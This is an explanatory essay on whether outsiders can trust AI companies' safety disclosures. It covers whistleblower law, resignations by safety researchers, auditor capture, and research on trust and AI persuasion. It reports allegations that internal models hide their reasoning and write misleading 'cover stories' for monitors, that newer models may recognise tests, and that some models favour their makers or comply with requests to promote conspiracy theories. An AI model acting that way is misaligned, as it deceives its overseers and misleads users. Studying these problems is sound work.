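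State AI laws still formed a patchwork in December 2026. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the new Congress might bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork. If Congress does override California's SB 53, companies could stop making any disclosures they make only because the state requires them.

### Who protects an insider who talks?

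Employees are often best placed to expose a false disclosure, but contracts can silence them, as OpenAI's exit agreements once did to people who left. SB 53 bars developers from using rules or contracts to silence employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

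Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must give whistleblowers monthly updates on the investigation. Steptoe notes that employees who suffer retaliation can sue. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, even though contractors may write training examples or score a model's answers. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but not to newspapers.

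Suppose an engineer finds training data that rewards a chatbot for praising its owner's politics. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the engineer, because the finding isn't catastrophic and the engineer's job may not involve critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law might help, but only if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law, such as one against deceiving consumers.

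Protection in the EU is wider in some ways. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press.

### What the insiders of autumn 2026 alleged

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. Coxon told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would.

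Coxon left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest. His departure is a costly signal in Spence's sense, because someone who only wanted to raise the company's value would have done better to stay. It is good evidence that he believed his warning, though he still held shares in OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence that the warning is correct, since sincere people can be wrong, and it hardly bears on why executives issue similar warnings.

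Neither company immediately answered a request for comment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making a superintelligent AI safe. The admission was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is more believable than a reassurance would have been, though sceptics who regard warnings as marketing will find it less convincing.

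David Robinson was better placed to judge what OpenAI told the public. He helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay published on 3 October, after he resigned, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation. He was accusing them of carelessness rather than deceit, and he described his former colleagues as hard-working people who "try to make good choices".

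OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. The shelved Astra launch supports the claim about holding back models, but holding back one model does not resolve Robinson's complaint about the company's culture.

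On 24 November the news site Axios published a broader account based on more than two dozen unnamed people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, noting that it had delayed one model's training to improve security.

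With so many sources, the disagreement inside the companies is very probably real. But readers can't tell how many employees share the fear or which sources saw the evidence themselves. Exaggerating is also less risky for anonymous sources than it would have been for Coxon or Robinson, although a reporter who knows the sources' names can check some of their claims.

The sources allege that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, a model might have an objective that its developer neither intended nor understands. But Mills reports no claim that a company deliberately gave a model a secret loyalty.

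The Axios report shows that people will tell a journalist about a fear that many of their colleagues share. But if only five engineers know a secret, their employer could easily work out who had talked, so we can't use the report to estimate how often such secrets leak.

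## Would people who distrust AI companies have reason to believe the evidence?

Very few people will read an AI company's training records or check a cryptographic proof. Most will hear from somebody else that the company passed an audit, and a person who distrusts the company may distrust that source too. Whether they should believe the result depends on how good the audit was and who ran it, but finding out whether they will believe it requires experiments.

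### Trust and trustworthiness

Companies often say they want to rebuild public trust. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should instead be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", because trust is only worth having if the people who receive it are trustworthy. The financier Bernie Madoff defrauded people of billions of dollars for almost two decades, and O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) point out in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* that nobody thinks more trust would have helped his victims. They add that many such failures exploit a gap in knowledge between the two sides. The gap between an AI company and its users is enormous.

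In her Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that audit should be linked to trust only because a good audit shows who is trustworthy and who isn't. If no company could fail an audit, the public would learn nothing from a company passing it, even if people found the result reassuring.

In her BBC piece *A Point of View*, O'Neill is sceptical about disclosure as a remedy because many people won't find published information, won't understand it, or won't know whether to believe it. A nurse who wonders whether a chatbot's advice favours a drug company gets little help from a long risk report or a 19-megabyte proof. O'Neill gives more weight to conduct, such as a shop's promise to take back unwanted purchases with no questions asked. That promise is a costly signal, since a shop with shoddy goods would lose money on it.

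Evidence always leaves some need for trust. In a lecture, O'Neill says that all guarantees are incomplete and that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. Even users with a cryptographic proof have to trust whoever searched the model for hidden objectives.

REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of Onora O'Neill's research, reports her view that suspicion is unjustified as a general attitude and needs particular reasons in particular contexts. This is close to particularism about conspiracy theories. Her view may be a little too strict, because a general record can itself be a reason for suspicion. The auditors whom Gujarat's factories chose and paid reported so many false readings that it would be sensible to doubt anyone hired in the same way.

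### When the auditor may be captured

Call an auditor captured if it would report a clean result whatever it found. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective and a 50% chance that the company has captured the auditor. The test is the fairly good one from the earlier example, which catches 60% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm on 5% of innocent models. If *c* is the chance of capture, then:

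P(clean report | hidden objective) = c + (1 − c) × 0.40

P(clean report | no hidden objective) = c + (1 − c) × 0.95

With *c* at 0.5, these come to 0.70 and 0.975, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.72. A clean report should lower the sceptic's suspicion from 50% to about 42%. If the sceptic trusted the auditor completely, it would fall to 30%.

The clean report should also raise the sceptic's estimate of the chance that the auditor is captured, from 50% to about 60%, because a captured auditor always reports a clean result and an honest one sometimes doesn't. An alarm from the same auditor would raise the sceptic's suspicion of a hidden objective to 92%, the same as if the sceptic trusted the auditor, because a captured auditor would never raise an alarm.

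The calculation so far assumes that guilty and innocent companies are equally likely to capture their auditors, but a guilty company has more reason to try. If the chance of capture is 80% for guilty companies and 20% for innocent ones, a clean report lowers suspicion only to about 48%.

How much a second auditor helps depends on whether the same company could have captured both. This table shows how suspicious the sceptic remains after every auditor reports a clean result. It assumes that honest auditors' tests make errors independently of one another.

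| The sceptic's view of the auditors | One clean report | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certainly honest | 30% | 15% | 1.3% |
| Each has its own 50% chance of capture | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| A 50% chance that all are captured, otherwise none | 42% | 38% | 36% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

When capture is shared, so that either all the auditors are captured or none are, a second auditor helps slightly, because if both are honest it may catch what the first missed. It adds nothing if it repeats the first one's test and makes the same errors. More auditors would add very little. Even with a perfect test and a hundred auditors, the suspicion could not fall below 33%, because the sceptic still thinks all hundred may be lying together.

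Auditors can share a weakness even if nobody has bribed them. If two evaluators both need a company's permission to see its private records, both have a reason to be gentle with it. And a company that gives both of them the same harmless model in place of the real one will fool them both, even if they are honest.

### Do checks change people's minds?

Post-election audits are a useful parallel because officials check a process that voters can't see and some voters expect fraud. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports survey experiments on 2,000 Americans, run through the polling company YouGov. One part varied what participants were told about an audit, and another varied several features of an audit at once to see which mattered most. Overall, how officials conducted the audit affected confidence in legitimate results much more than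 what the audit found.

Sceptics ought to care about procedure, because a result from a bad procedure is weak evidence. But people who attend mainly to procedure could also be persuaded by one that only looks good.

*Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes another experiment, in which people saw a graphic summarising a real audit's process, its results or both, while a control group saw one about recycling. Every version of the audit graphic increased the share of eligible voters who were confident in elections in the place audited, but seemingly not in elections elsewhere. People ought to respond in this limited way, and by the same logic a clean audit of one AI company shouldn't reassure anyone about its rivals.

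Research on government transparency is less encouraging. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies, found that transparency raised trust on average, but the effect size was only 0.13. The true effect may be even smaller. In a literature review, Ripamonti notes that many observational studies measure transparency and trust from the same source, which can inflate the link between them, and that experiments give more ambiguous results.

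The three experiments in *Transparency and trust* found that transparency did not increase trust in a government organisation and could reduce it when people were disappointed by how little the organisation disclosed. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested whether the right to see documents would by itself reassure people, and found that telling American adults about the Freedom of Information Act left their trust in government agencies unchanged or slightly lower.

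Sceptics may react to transparency differently from other people. In the online experiment in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, high transparency made government seem more benevolent to people who knew little about the subject and were disinclined to trust government, but not to equally uninformed people who were inclined to trust it.

These results are disappointing only if the aim is trust. *25 Years of Transparency Research* concludes that transparency is effective at reducing corruption and improving financial management, but less effective at producing trust. In O'Neill's view, disclosure is valuable if it makes an institution behave better, even if nobody thinks more highly of the institution.

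Labels are better at increasing trust. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, a sample matched to the Swiss census. In the survey, labels showing that an AI had passed an audit increased people's trust in it and their willingness to use it, both for minor uses, such as route planning, and for serious ones, such as medical diagnosis and loan approval. But people who see only the label can't tell a rigorous audit from a weak one, so a worthless label might have increased trust just as much. The people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) seem to have been aware of this danger. They liked labels best when an unbiased third party issued them, and one wanted a central authority so that companies couldn't invent their own.

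Someone who wants a fair loan decision also differs from someone who thinks the company has bought the certifier, because the second person will disbelieve the label too.

### Can evidence move a committed believer?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known test of whether evidence can change the minds of distrustful people. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. The treatment group discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to argue them out of it by answering their particular evidence. The control group discussed something unrelated with the same model. The conversations lasted about eight minutes.

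In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and 27.4% of the treatment group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not faded two months later. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell more among people with more trust in institutions and in generative AI, but the estimated falls among those with minimal trust in AI still ranged from about 7 to 14 points.

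The finding still looks sound, although *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had not screened participants quite as the paper said, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues had reported the problems themselves, and in September they released corrected data. The main analyses now included 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

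Later experiments also suggest that the AI persuades people mainly through facts. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversations with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which had 955 participants, the AI remained persuasive when people thought it was human. *Dialogues on Democracy* studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Tailoring the argument to a person's values worked no better than tailoring it to their information, and the firmest believers changed their views the most.

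An AI can present only the facts that are available, and soon after an event there may be few. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the experiment within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Compared with an irrelevant conversation, the dialogues reduced belief by about 7 points in each case, roughly half the earlier effect. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution. Belief fell, but trust in the official explanation did not rise. Follow-ups one to two months later found lower belief in some other conspiracy theories and no change in others.

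Most suspicions about AI companies are more like those about the shootings than those about the moon landings, because the deciding evidence is either missing or held by the company. These experiments suggest that a company would do better to answer a sceptic's specific point than to publish general assurances. For example, an essay about the company's values won't help someone who thinks a chatbot favours its owner; they need to see matched-name tests and the training records.

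### Can an AI vouch for its own maker?

A company has good reason to be careful about using its chatbot to persuade people who distrust it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told an AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be chance. Fact-checking across the first three studies classified 91% of the theories as false.

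The participants couldn't tell when the AI was misleading them. They rated it about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more when it argued for the theory than against it. Ordinary GPT-4o was almost as good at promoting false theories. Developers can limit the problem, since telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by about two thirds, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused the task. But the other three newer models in the study, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, usually complied.

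A chatbot that talks someone out of suspecting its maker has shown that it is persuasive, but it would also be persuasive if the suspicion were true. The facts it mentions may still be useful if the user can check them elsewhere.

There is also direct evidence that some models go easy on their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 damaging news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of question. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. The analysis allowed for some stories being worse than others and some models being kinder in general, so what remained was each company's special treatment of itself. On a scale where 1 means entirely favourable to one's own company and entirely unfavourable to the others, and 0 means impartial, the results were:

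| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. The differences are small, and nobody would notice them in a single conversation. The most lopsided answers are easier to see. In one example, which Finke and Casper chose because it was extreme, they gave Grok 4.3 an article about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts and asked how a user should treat xAI differently. Grok replied "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency.

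The newest models were the least partial at all four companies. That could be real progress, or the newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

The study doesn't show that anyone intended the favouritism. Finke and Casper consider three explanations: the companies may have deliberately trained the models to show it, it may be a side effect of training, or the models may have developed it as a goal of their own. An older experiment makes a side effect more plausible. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored a job candidate who praised GPT higher than one who praised Gemini, Google's model, by 5.17 to 4.98. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it slightly preferred the candidate who praised Gemini, which would be surprising if it were secretly loyal to OpenAI.

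The pattern also varies with the question. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the prompt mentioned Anthropic than when it mentioned another company. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models were biased against Google. A user who wants an AI's opinion of an AI company would do well to ask several models from different makers and give the most weight to checkable facts on which they agree.

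### Checks designed for sceptics

If sceptics distrust the evidence mainly because of who chose the auditor, they could choose the auditor themselves. Suppose the sceptic from the earlier example thinks an auditor picked by the company's critics has only a 10% chance of being captured. One clean report from that auditor would then lower the sceptic's suspicion from 50% to 33%, about as much as two clean reports from separately hired auditors who each have a 50% chance of being captured. Brundage and colleagues mention a precedent from arms control, where rival states have inspected each other's missile facilities.

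Critics might pick an auditor who is determined to find fault. If there is a 30% chance that the auditor would raise an alarm whatever it found, an alarm should raise a neutral person's suspicion from 5% to only about 10%, instead of to 39%. A clean report from that auditor is still just as convincing, because an auditor determined to condemn the company would not have written one. So an auditor chosen by critics is most valuable when it finds nothing. When it raises an alarm, it should publish a demonstration that others can repeat. The company would need a right to reject candidates on security grounds, but that right should be limited so that the company doesn't end up choosing the auditor.

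Before the test, both sides could also agree in writing on the exact suspicion, the method, and how far each possible result should change their minds. Finke and Casper did part of this when they publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before running their experiment, which stopped them from picking a flattering analysis afterwards. A sceptic who thinks the suspicion is 50% likely to be true, and who fully trusts the auditor, might write that a clean result would lower her estimate to 30% and an alarm would raise it to 92%. If she can't name any result that would lower her suspicion, everyone learns this before spending money on the audit. The company should make a commitment too, for instance to withdraw the model if the agreed test finds favouritism.

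A company could offer anyone, say, $10 million for proof of a secret loyalty in its model, with a third party holding the money and judges whom the critics accept. How much an unclaimed prize proves depends on who searched and what they could see. Suppose outsiders with only ordinary chat access would have a 5% chance of finding a real loyalty within a year. A year without a winner would then lower a 50% suspicion only to 49%.

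An unclaimed prize is much stronger evidence if employees are allowed to claim it. If 20 people knew of the hidden loyalty and the money gave each a 5% chance of exposing it in a year, the chance of all 20 keeping quiet would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and a year without a winner would lower the suspicion from 50% to 26%. Offering the prize would also be riskier for a guilty company, which would be paying its own staff to expose it, than for a company that honestly believed in its model and expected to keep its money.

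Organisers could measure how hard a hidden loyalty is to find by including decoys, models in which a third party has planted one. If searchers exposed eight decoys out of ten and found nothing in the real model, a sceptic could use 80% as a rough catch rate and, ignoring false alarms, lower their suspicion of the real model from 50% to about 17%. The company might have hidden its objective better than the decoy makers hid theirs, so it would make sense for sceptics to help build the decoys.

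### When disbelief is reasonable

A sceptic whose suspicion is still at 42% after a clean audit has not reasoned badly. Neither has someone who gives almost no weight to a company's summary of its own tests, or who notices that all the auditors depended on the same permission. A person who can't judge any of the evidence may reasonably stay unsure and watch what informed critics do, because a critic who withdraws an accusation after seeing the records gives something up.

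Distrust of an auditor should rest on something anyone can check other than the unwelcome result, such as who paid the auditor, who chose it, or whether it has a record of false reports. The same reason should also apply when the auditor's findings are welcome. Someone who dismisses METR as too close to Anthropic when it calls the risk low, but quotes it as an authority when it criticises the company, needs to explain the difference. One explanation is that criticism from a friendly auditor is stronger evidence than praise. That justifies giving the praise less weight, but it doesn't justify treating the praise as further proof of guilt.

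Evidence cannot change a sceptic's mind if she responds to each clean report by raising her estimate that the auditor was captured just enough to cancel it. To remain at 49% after clean reports from five separately chosen auditors, she must have thought each of them about 98.5% likely to be captured. Few people would have said that beforehand, least of all about auditors they had helped to choose. If she accepted an auditor in March and calls it corrupt in June, and nothing has changed except that it has issued a clean report, her doubt is no longer based on evidence.
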